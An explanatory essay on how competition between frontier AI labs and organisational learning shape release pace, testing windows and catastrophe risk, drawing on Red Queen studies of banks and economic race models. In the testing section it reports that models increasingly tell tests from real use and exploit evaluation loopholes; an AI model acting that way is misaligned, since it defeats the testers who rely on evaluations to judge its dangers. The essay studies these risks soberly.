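# Competition, organisational learning and the pace of AI development

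## What a race between AI developers is, and how organisations learn

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each releases new ones every few months. Competition affects this pace, because a company has reason to hurry when a rival is close. Learning affects it too, because companies get better at building models by building them and by studying what others have built. Competition and learning can reinforce each other. Both also affect safety, because someone has to find out what a new model can do before many people start using it, and that takes time.

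A *frontier lab*, or lab for short, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The American labs include OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

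### From training to release

General-purpose AI models learn from data rather than from hand-written rules, and a lab builds one in stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*. In post-training, they refine the base model, for example by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. They then combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful content. After deploying the system, they monitor it, collect feedback and issue updates. In practice,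 the stages overlap, and a lab may return to an earlier one.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and safety testing until a model meets their specifications, and monitoring after release is also a form of testing. But the tests that matter most for a release decision need a near-final model. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, so a result from the base model, or from a version a few weeks old, may understate what the released model can do. The *testing window*, the time testers have with a near-final model before its release, therefore opens late. By then the lab has spent most of the model's development cost (hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch), and each further week of testing delays sales by a week.

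Test results can change how a developer releases a model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, a testing period of a given length may provide less assurance than it used to. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

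The start of *internal deployment* also matters, as well as the moment of public release. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release, and that work can include research on the next model. Outsiders know especially little about this use. A lab could give testers months with a model before public release while its own staff rely on it from the first day.

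### The race and its rewards

An *innovation race* is a contest in which a firm's reward depends on developing something before its rivals do. Economists often start from the patent race, where the first firm to finish gets an exclusive right and the runner-up gets nothing. In the race between AI labs, a lab that comes second can still sell its model, there is no agreed finishing line, and the contest starts again with the next model. The early lab wins a head start. How hard the labs race should therefore depend on how much a head start is worth and how quickly that value falls when a lab is late.

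Customers are the most obvious reward. A business that builds its software around one model has to rewrite and retest that software to switch to another, so an early supplier may keep customers after a better model appears. This effect is weaker where switching is easy, as it is for many uses. A lab with the best current model can also make a stronger case to investors for funding the next one, which matters because training is so expensive. Researchers with rare skills can choose their employer, and many prefer to work at the labs with the best models and the most computing power.

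User data is the reward most specific to this industry. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers study feedback and performance after release and use what they find to improve the system. By their count, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. A lab that releases early starts learning from its users early, so a lead in the market also becomes a lead in knowledge.

Being late also has some advantages. A follower can copy what worked and avoid what failed, both at lower cost, so a month's delay is not always ruinous. But a lab that adds a month of tests bears all the lost sales itself, while much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on others. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

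Fast work is not necessarily careless. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, review earlier research on product development, including an analysis of 75 projects in which faster development correlated with higher product quality. This may be because well-run firms are both quicker and better. Customers would also notice this kind of quality, but they might never see a rare, dangerous capability, so a firm gets little market feedback on whether it looked hard enough for one.

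### Organisational learning

*Organisational learning* is a lasting change in what an organisation can do, resulting from its own experience or that of others. If an engineer learns how to rescue a failing training run and then leaves, the lab has learned only if she left behind a tool, a written procedure or colleagues who can do the same.

The simplest source of learning is repetition. A team that has done a job many times makes fewer mistakes and wastes less. Deliberate experiment is more important in research, where a lab can train and compare many small models before committing to an expensive large one. Organisations also learn from failures that they notice, record and survive. And they learn from rivals, by reading their papers, hiring their staff, using their products, or seeing from their success that something is possible. When other firms can use knowledge that one firm paid to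 produce, economists call that knowledge a *spillover*. In *Red Queen competition*, one firm's learning pushes its rivals to learn, and their learning pushes the first firm to learn again.

Some evidence supports tolerating failure. Tang and colleagues cite a comparison of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes group produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate. How this applies to AI labs depends on the kind of failure. When a small experiment fails, the lab loses some computing time and learns what not to do. It can learn just as much from a failure after release, but other people bear the harm.

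Tang and colleagues also tried to measure trial and error in AI research directly, using revisions to preprints, which are papers that researchers post before formal publication. They found that in 2019 an updated version appeared every 41 days and that authors had updated about a third of AI preprints at least twice. Revisions are a crude measure because authors also revise papers to fix references, and a lab's most valuable lessons may never appear in a paper.

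### The learning curve

For repetition there is a formula. A *learning curve* describes the regular fall in cost or time per unit as an organisation's cumulative experience grows. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in 1936 from the production of aircraft. In its usual form it is

cost(n) = cost(1) × n^(−b)

where cost(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b says how steep the curve is. Whenever n doubles, the cost shrinks by the same factor, 2^(−b). On an "80 percent curve" that factor is 0.8, which makes b = −log₂(0.8), or about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

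Each doubling saves the same percentage but takes longer to reach than the last. A firm that has made one unit needs to make only one more to double its experience, while a firm that has made 100 needs another 100, which on this curve lowers the cost from about 23 to about 18. Experience therefore favours early movers, but it also lets followers narrow the gap, because a newcomer doubles its experience much sooner than an established firm does.

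The learning curve fits AI models less well than aircraft, because it needs a unit that stays the same and no lab sets out to build the same frontier model twice. It is unclear whether n should count finished models, large training runs or small experiments, which accumulate at very different rates. Labs have also bought far more computing power while gaining experience, so an observer who sees a better model arrive sooner cannot tell from that alone how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from spending. A new method can make old experience less useful and put everyone back near the start of the curve. The formula is best read as a description of routine work inside a lab, such as keeping a large training run going, and as only an analogy for research.

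### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI rates a model as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

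GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

That description suggests that the lead passed between companies more often than it did. A later Epoch AI table, with data as of 1 September 2026, lists the maker of each record-setting model. It also shows 17 changes, but only nine were from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model. By the table's dates, OpenAI led for about 80 percent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, once for seven months without a break. Anthropic and Google led for two to twelve weeks at a time.

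The margins are also small. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, and acknowledges that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. In the earlier edition, their order is reversed.

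Time at the top also differs from a *lead*, which is the time by which one lab is ahead of the next at a given level of capability. GPT-5 was the top model for 61 days, but the first model from another company to reach its score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out 103 days after it. The lead is more useful for estimating how much time a leading lab could spend on tests without falling behind.

The index has risen by roughly 14 to 15 points a year, a little over half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since September 2024. The higher comes from its earlier analysis of data to December 2025, which found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The 90 percent ranges were 13 to 18 and 6 to 11, so the acceleration looks real, though its date is uncertain by more than a year. There are signs that the pace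 has increased again. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, when the earlier trend pointed to about 168. However, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the index's statistical method, so the new score may not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own by the end of February 2025. The explanation could be rivalry, labs learning from one another, or a good idea that had become feasible for all of them at about the same time. The index cannot show which is right, but individual episodes provide somewhat better evidence. The questions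 for each episode are whether rivalry raised the pace, whether learning raised it, and what happened to the time for assessment.

The releases of November 2026 show why these questions are hard to answer. Anthropic released a new flagship model on 9 November, Google on 10 November and OpenAI on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' announcements. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so no lab could have built a model in response to a rival's in eight days. A lab could have brought forward the release of a model it already had, but it would have to shorten the final work on the model or the tests to do so. The dates do not show whether any of the three did this.

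## Illinois banks: how competitors make one another learn

Testing whether competition makes firms learn takes many firms over many years, some with strong rivals and some with weak ones, rather than a handful of release dates. Retail banking in Illinois met these conditions. For most of the twentieth century, state law restricted branch banking, so Illinois had thousands of mostly small banks that competed locally. William Barnett and Morten Hansen used these banks' history in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996), which combined research on organisational learning with research on how competition affects which firms survive.

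The title refers to Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she has to run as fast as she can just to stay in place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the character in 1973 to describe species that keep evolving without gaining on one another. Firms in Red Queen competition may likewise improve a great deal while their market shares barely change.

### The loop

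Suppose a bank starts losing depositors to a rival across the street. Its managers were content with last year's results, but now they look for improvements. They begin with small changes to what they already do, such as longer opening hours or quicker loan approval, and they stop when results are acceptable again. If the bank keeps the new practice, it has learned something and become a stronger competitor. It wins back depositors, so the rival's results get worse and the rival's managers start looking for improvements too. Whatever they find puts the first bank under pressure again.

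This argument rests on an older theory of management, by Herbert Simon, James March and others, in which managers look for a solution that is good enough rather than the best one. A firm without competitors would soon stop searching. When firms compete, each firm's solution creates a problem for its rivals, so they start searching again, even though no manager is trying to be the best. Managers may also judge their results against those of their rivals, so that their standard for "good enough" rises as the rivals improve.

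### Detecting learning in failure rates

Lessons learned inside a small bank rarely leave a record, so Barnett and Hansen looked for their consequences in failure rates, the rates at which operating firms close. Current competition should raise a bank's failure rate. But if banks also learn from competition, a bank that has already lived through strong competition should be less likely to fail than a similar bank that has not. The second half of the loop needs a separate test of whether a bank is more likely to fail when its *rivals* have lived through strong competition.

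Barnett and Hansen predicted that only recent competitive experience would help a bank. They expected that experience from the distant past would make failure more likely, and so would experience with many, varied cohorts of rivals (groups of firms that entered the market at about the same time). Their estimates for the Illinois banks supported these predictions.

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, set out a closely related model in detail and applied it to American computer makers. In simplified notation, it is

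failure rate = baseline × exp(aK + b₁R + b₂D)

The baseline covers the firm's time in the market, its size, the state of the economy and its current number of competitors. K is the number of different rivals the firm has ever faced. R and D are its recent and distant competitive experience, measured in rival-years, so ten rivals for one year make ten rival-years. A positive coefficient means that the quantity makes failure more likely. Red Queen theory predicts that a, the coefficient on K, is positive, because adapting to each new rival burdens the firm. It also predicts that b₁, the coefficient on R, is negative, meaning that recent experience makes failure less likely. If b₂, the coefficient on D, is positive, distant experience makes failure more likely.

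The model divides each past year of competition between recent and distant experience, rather than setting a cut-off date. A fraction 1/√d of the competition a firm faced d years ago counts as recent, and the rest counts as distant. Two firms might each have accumulated 40 rival-years. If the first faced ten rivals in each of the last four years, about 28 of its rival-years count as recent and 12 as distant. If the second faced ten rivals a year from 20 to 17 years ago and none since, only about nine count as recent and 31 as distant. If the theory is right, the second firm is in more danger.

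A 2004 study of hard disk drive manufacturers by Barnett and another co-author gives an idea of the size of such effects. It covered 171 manufacturers worldwide from 1956 to 1998, 157 of which left the market. Every ten rival-years a firm had faced while small lowered its exit rate by about 11 percent. The evidence for the second half of the loop was weaker. Rivals that had faced competition while small did raise a firm's exit rate, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level in the preferred version of the model. Competition that a firm had faced while large had no detectable effect on its own survival.

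Failure rates are indirect evidence of learning, because competition also removes weak firms. If the worst banks in a crowded town close, the remaining ones will be better than average even if none of them has learned anything. The harm from old experience is some evidence against this explanation. If competition only removed generally weak firms, the survivors of an old contest should still be stronger than average, yet they were more likely to fail. But the old contest may have selected banks suited to conditions that no longer exist, which would also explain the harm. The studies provide stronger evidence that competitive history affects failure rates than that learning is the reason.

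The kinds of history are also hard to separate. Among the microcomputer makers that Barnett and Pontikes studied, the correlation was 0.89 between recent and distant experience, and 0.98 between recent experience and the number of different rivals. The estimates of their separate effects therefore depend on a small part of the variation between firms, so I trust their signs more than their exact sizes.

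### When the loop harms a firm

Old experience harms firms through what researchers call a *competency trap*. A firm that has used one method for years gets good results from it. A new method may be better in the long run, but the firm would do worse with it at first for lack of practice. The old method therefore looks better whenever the firm compares the two, and each further year of practice widens the gap. Managers can make sensible decisions at every step and still end up with an outdated method.

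In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March explained why good learners are especially prone to this. *Exploitation* is the refinement of what an organisation already knows how to do. *Exploration* is the search for something new, which usually fails and takes longer to produce results when it succeeds. An organisation that responds quickly to results therefore drifts towards exploitation, because its results are quicker and more certain.

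March illustrated the problem with a computer simulation. In the simulation, the members of an organisation hold different beliefs and gradually adopt its official ones, while the organisation updates its official beliefs by learning from the members who have been right more often. When members adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because everyone agreed before it had learned what the dissenters knew. Slower members kept their unusual beliefs for longer, which gave the organisation time to learn from the correct ones.

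Varied rivals cause a different problem, because adapting to each group takes resources and one adaptation can undo another. A bank might dismiss staff to cut costs and compete with one cohort of rivals, then find that it needs those staff to compete with the next cohort on service.

In Barnett and Pontikes's model of this trade-off, if we ignore the difference between recent and distant experience, a firm's history multiplies its failure rate by exp(aK + bT). K is the number of different rivals the firm has faced, T is its total rival-years, and a and b are their effects. When a is positive and b is negative, history helps the firm only if T/K, the average number of years it has competed with each rival, is greater than a/|b|. A long contest with a few rivals therefore strengthens a firm, while short encounters with many can weaken it. In the microcomputer data, the average history was about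 663 rival-years spread over 331 different rivals, or roughly two years with each.

### What happened to the survivors

Barnett and Sorenson (2002), in *The Red Queen in organizational creation and development*, returned to the Illinois banks, using data from 1900 to 1993 to study bank growth and the founding of new banks. Red Queen competition led some banks to grow quickly and put strong pressure on their rivals. It also helped create barriers to entry, because new banks faced competitors that had already learned from competing with one another. But as established banks' experience aged, competency traps eventually slowed their growth and made the market easier to enter. Banks also grew more slowly, and were more likely to face new entrants, when their competitors varied widely.

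Barnett and Pontikes studied experienced competitors that entered a new market. Their data covered 2,602 makers of general-purpose computers in the United States. Some firms that made midrange computers, which were smaller than mainframes but larger than desktop machines, moved into microcomputers. Barnett and Pontikes predicted that a history of competition in the midrange market would make these firms more likely to fail in the new one, because they had adapted closely to different conditions. They also predicted that such firms would be especially eager to move, because their managers would mistake success in one market for a general ability to change. The evidence supported both predictions. In *The Red Queen among Organizations*, Barnett concluded more generally that survivors become stronger competitors only in the kinds of market where they have succeeded.

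Barnett and Pontikes counted a firm as having left the market if a considerably larger firm bought it. Some of those sales may have been good outcomes for the owners, so an exit is not always a failure.

### From banks to AI labs

None of these studies measured safety or the time between products, so we can only infer what they imply for AI labs. The premise is that firms learn what competition rewards. A lab finds out within days if customers prefer a rival's model or if that model scores higher on a benchmark. It can then look for improvements close to its current practice, such as training more on the kinds of task in the benchmark or shortening the steps between finishing a model and releasing it. The market gives little feedback on rare dangers, so competition would give a lab much more practice at shipping models and raising scores than at finding those dangers.

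This could create pressure to shorten testing even if everyone at the lab cared about safety as much as before. If a lab learns to build a model in half the time but its testers still need six weeks, testing takes up a larger share of the schedule, and six weeks is a longer delay relative to its rivals' pace.

Competition rewards some safety work. A business will avoid a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, and a lab that loses a contract for this reason has as much cause to look for improvements as one that loses it over price. Some of what a lab learns about shipping quickly, such as how to automate its tests, also helps its safety testers. Competition probably rewards safety work least when the harms are rare or fall mainly on people other than the lab's customers.

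Several differences between banks and AI labs weaken the comparison. Illinois had thousands of banks and many failures, while there are only a few frontier labs and hardly any have closed, so nobody can estimate a similar statistical model for them. Google and Meta can also use money from their other businesses to pay for an unsuccessful AI model. In the disk drive industry, large firms gained no detectable strength from competition, perhaps because they could absorb the pressure, and the same may be true of the largest AI developers. Labs also learn from one another through spillovers, so a lab can become stronger without much competitive experience of its own.

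Other differences make the loop look stronger among labs. The leading American labs have competed with the same few rivals for several years, and the model predicts the most benefit from competition in that situation. Competition among banks also gives at least some reward for prudence, because reckless loans may cause a bank to fail, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous model might lose little if the harm falls on others.

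A lab that has released many models without a serious accident may conclude that its tests are good, just as the midrange computer makers concluded that they were good at change. But if its earlier models could only answer questions and a new one can carry out long tasks on its own, that record is weak evidence that the old tests will find the new model's dangers.

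## Three labs in a calculated race: how much speed comes from rivalry

Economists can estimate how much rivalry speeds up AI development by modelling the industry with and without it and comparing the pace, since nobody can rerun the real industry with fewer rivals. The estimate depends heavily on their assumptions, but working through the calculation shows which assumptions matter and why labs might race even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

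### From patent races to AI races

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled a race in which each firm decides once, at the start, how much to invest in research. A larger investment makes success more likely in every later month, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm ignores how its investment reduces its rivals' chances, so together they spend more than they would if they could agree. When another firm enters, each one invests a little less because its chance of winning has fallen, but the industry still tends to succeed earlier.

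In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed the earlier model so that firms pay for research month by month until one wins, instead of committing all the money up front. They found that a new rival then leads each firm to spend more per month, not less, because the race is likely to end sooner and each firm expects to pay for fewer months. AI labs resemble both models, since they commit to chips and data centres years ahead but pay for staff and electricity as they go.

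In a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, two firms can see who is ahead and adjust their effort as they complete the several steps needed to win. Both work hardest when they are close together. As the gap widens, the follower slows down because it will probably lose, and the leader can slow down too, though it still works harder than the follower. If labs behave like this, they should speed up when a rival gains on them.

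Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that none of these models includes a danger that all the firms share. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the highest skill after subtracting its precautions wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. A highly skilled team can be careful and still win. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can hostility between them, because losing then matters more. More surprisingly, so can information, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to cut precautions. However, each team chooses only once, so the model can't be used to predict how long the race lasts.

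### Compute, capability and danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three labs and estimates its length, among other quantities. The race takes place during a hypothetical future *takeoff period*, which starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. This period is much longer than the weeks or months between today's releases.

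Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. All three need the same chips, so more compute for one use leaves less for the others. In the baseline, racing labs use 50 percent of their compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

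Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows according to

pace of capability growth = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and K is the lab's total compute. The term φ(F) represents the help that AI models give to AI research, and it increases tenfold over the period. The exponent of 0.5 means that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Progress accelerates, so a lab that needs 18 months in total reaches the halfway point after about 15.

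Capability also brings danger, which Gan interprets as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The *hazard* is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of capability growth] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and a slower pace reduces it. S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers. At the baseline spending on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

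The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard added up over the whole period. An H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Gan assumes that three quarters of H arises in the second half of the capability scale, which at full speed takes only the last three months, so there would be very little time to assess the models that pose the most risk.

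### Why halving research costs only four months

Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. It might seem that the takeoff period should double to 36 months. In Gan's model, with x in percent, the length of the period, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For 25 percent, √(50/25) is about 1.41 and 2^1.5 − 1 is about 1.83. Their product is 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power of 1.84, T is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months, so the lab arrives only about four months later.

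Part of the explanation is the exponent of 0.5, which means that half the research compute still produces 71 percent of the pace. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25. The rest is due to compute growth, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips, and so makes up some of the lost time.

Small cuts to the lab's research share therefore lengthen the takeoff period only slightly. To double it to 36 months, the lab would have to reduce that share to about 3.4 percent. If the lab instead raced as hard as it could and moved every spare chip into research, the period would shorten only to 14.6 months. Both results depend on the assumed exponent, and nobody knows its true value for research done largely by AI models.

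### What a lab gains by arriving a month earlier

At the end of the period, one lab wins a commercial prize. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three arrive together. The prize is half of the total value at stake, and the labs divide the other half equally regardless of who wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the total value.

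Gan measures the benefit of delay by the *value of a month*, V, which is how much cumulative hazard falls if arrival is one month later. An extra month gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also adds a month of exposure to dangerous models. At the baseline racing speed, the first effect lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points and the second raises it by 2.6, so V is about 8.3 percentage points a month (the difference is due to rounding). If all three labs slowed their research enough to arrive a month later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

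A racing lab weighs this against what it would lose by being late. Arriving a month earlier gains it 0.25 percent from receiving its payoff sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. Its own speed adds only a third of V to the industry's hazard, because the other two labs' models account for the rest. It therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches the combined 2.75 percent, which happens when V is 8.25 percent.

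A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab, changes both the gain from speeding up and the danger counted against it. If all three labs arrive a month earlier, no lab's odds improve, so the gain is only 0.25 percent, and the danger from all three counts in full. The labs would jointly want to stop speeding up once V reached 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of the level that a racing lab accepts.

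Two forces separate these levels, the contest for the prize and the *hazard externality*. The externality arises because each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. A lab that goes faster puts its two rivals' businesses at risk as well as its own, but has no financial reason to count their losses. The public's losses are left out of both each lab's own choice and Gan's common rule, which is the research share that would be best for the labs themselves. A rule that also protected everyone else might therefore be slower still.

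### How much the contest explains

Gan removes the two forces separately and then together. The baseline results are below. The 37-month figure for the case without the hazard externality comes from applying the equation for T to Gan's research share.

| Forces at work | V at which labs stop speeding up (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
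| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction under a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

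The order matters because each force strengthens the other. The hazard externality alone raises the level of V at which labs stop by 0.5 points, from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The contest alone raises it by 2.5 points. Together they raise it by 8, so 5 of the 8 points exist only because both forces are present. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take much bigger risks for the same prize. No single way of dividing those 5 points is uniquely correct, and the 91 percent figure includes all of them in the contest's share.

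These percentages are for risk, and the effect on speed is somewhat different. The common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff period. Removing the contest accounts for about 37 of those months if it is done first and about 32 if it is done second, so rivalry for the prize explains roughly 60 to 70 percent of the difference in time.

The contest explains less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest first then accounts for 69 percent of the gap in risk, and removing it second accounts for 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains the larger part.

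The common rule in the table is close to a pause, because labs would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on capability research for almost six years. Over that period, their total compute would grow about 2,900-fold at the assumed rate, which may be impossible. Gan also considers a common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months. Under that rule, the best research share is 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

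### What Gan assumed and what the model found

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 50 percent research share of racing labs are inputs to the model. Gan took the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and assumed the third. He then chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that racing labs would pick 50 percent. The model therefore illustrates how strong a contest would have to be to explain an assumed amount of racing, but it cannot be evidence that labs race or that they would take 18 months.

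This procedure attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces cannot explain. Real labs might hurry because their investors are impatient, their managers enjoy being first, or they think the danger is small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, labs in the model would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs, but a lab whose managers held such views might hurry even without a rival.

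The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and hurrying through it avoids more danger. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on research would do better by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as possible than by matching them, so 50 percent cannot be an equilibrium, where no lab gains by changing its choice alone. If Gan keeps the baseline strength of the contest instead of refitting it, the labs race at the maximum of 95 percent. A short takeoff therefore makes the race faster, even though the fit fails. Such a short takeoff is plausible, because the medians of the AI Futures Project's own published forecasts for this stretch run from nine to 18 months.

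Other simplifications affect how well the model applies to real labs. Each lab picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so it cannot speed up when a rival gains on it. Revenue during the race does not count. Labs also learn nothing from one another in the baseline, which leaves out spillovers and the mutual learning of Red Queen competition.

### More labs, open research and restraint by one lab

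With two labs instead of three, each devotes 11 percent of its compute to research, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each devotes the maximum of 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. When there are more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed adds.

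These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds the same amount of danger, research shares can fall as labs enter, but overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms increases the danger, but for a different reason. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so a firm that puts more into speed has less for safety. Gan holds safety spending fixed, and his labs speed up by taking compute from customers. Gan also gives each new lab its own compute, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues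 divide a fixed pool among the firms and find that the share going to speed rises with the number of firms.

Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Above the critical number, it also raises the risk of catastrophe. Below that number, it may lower the risk, because firms can spend more on safety without giving up speed. Limiting compute in markets with few firms could therefore increase the risk.

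In Gan's model, complete openness slows labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each lab's research also makes every lab's models more dangerous at the same time, so the lab bears the full danger its work adds. In practice, publication is much less open. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, private research brings the contest back, and foreign rivals can use the findings too. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse of published research, which could make openness more dangerous.

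Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if all three labs followed it. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself, since the probability would still fall to about 61 percent if its rivals did not react.

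In Gan's model, rivals can also speed up in response to a small act of restraint, if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so a small cut by one lab has no first-order effect on the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, find that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed. How much a lab can achieve by slowing down first therefore depends on the model.

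Labs respond to better safety research by racing faster, which offsets part of its benefit. If safety knowledge accumulated 25 percent faster and labs kept their research share unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of delay would remove less danger at the slower speeds where labs might otherwise stop, so they would raise their research share to 61 percent, and the probability would fall only to 66 percent. If every lab instead devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety, the probability would be 53.6 percent with racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

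### Labs that can watch and respond

Gan's labs could not keep to a voluntary limit, because each would gain by breaking it and the others could not respond. Real labs see at least some of what their rivals do. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, study two firms that can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. *Racing* means going at full speed, and *pacing* means keeping level with the threshold.

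When both firms move at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate α from its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β from its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing instead of pacing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to λ. If λ is lower than this gain, both do better by racing, and pacing cannot last. If the rival will race anyway, a firm gains more from racing, (1 − g)α, because it avoids falling behind. Racing together therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

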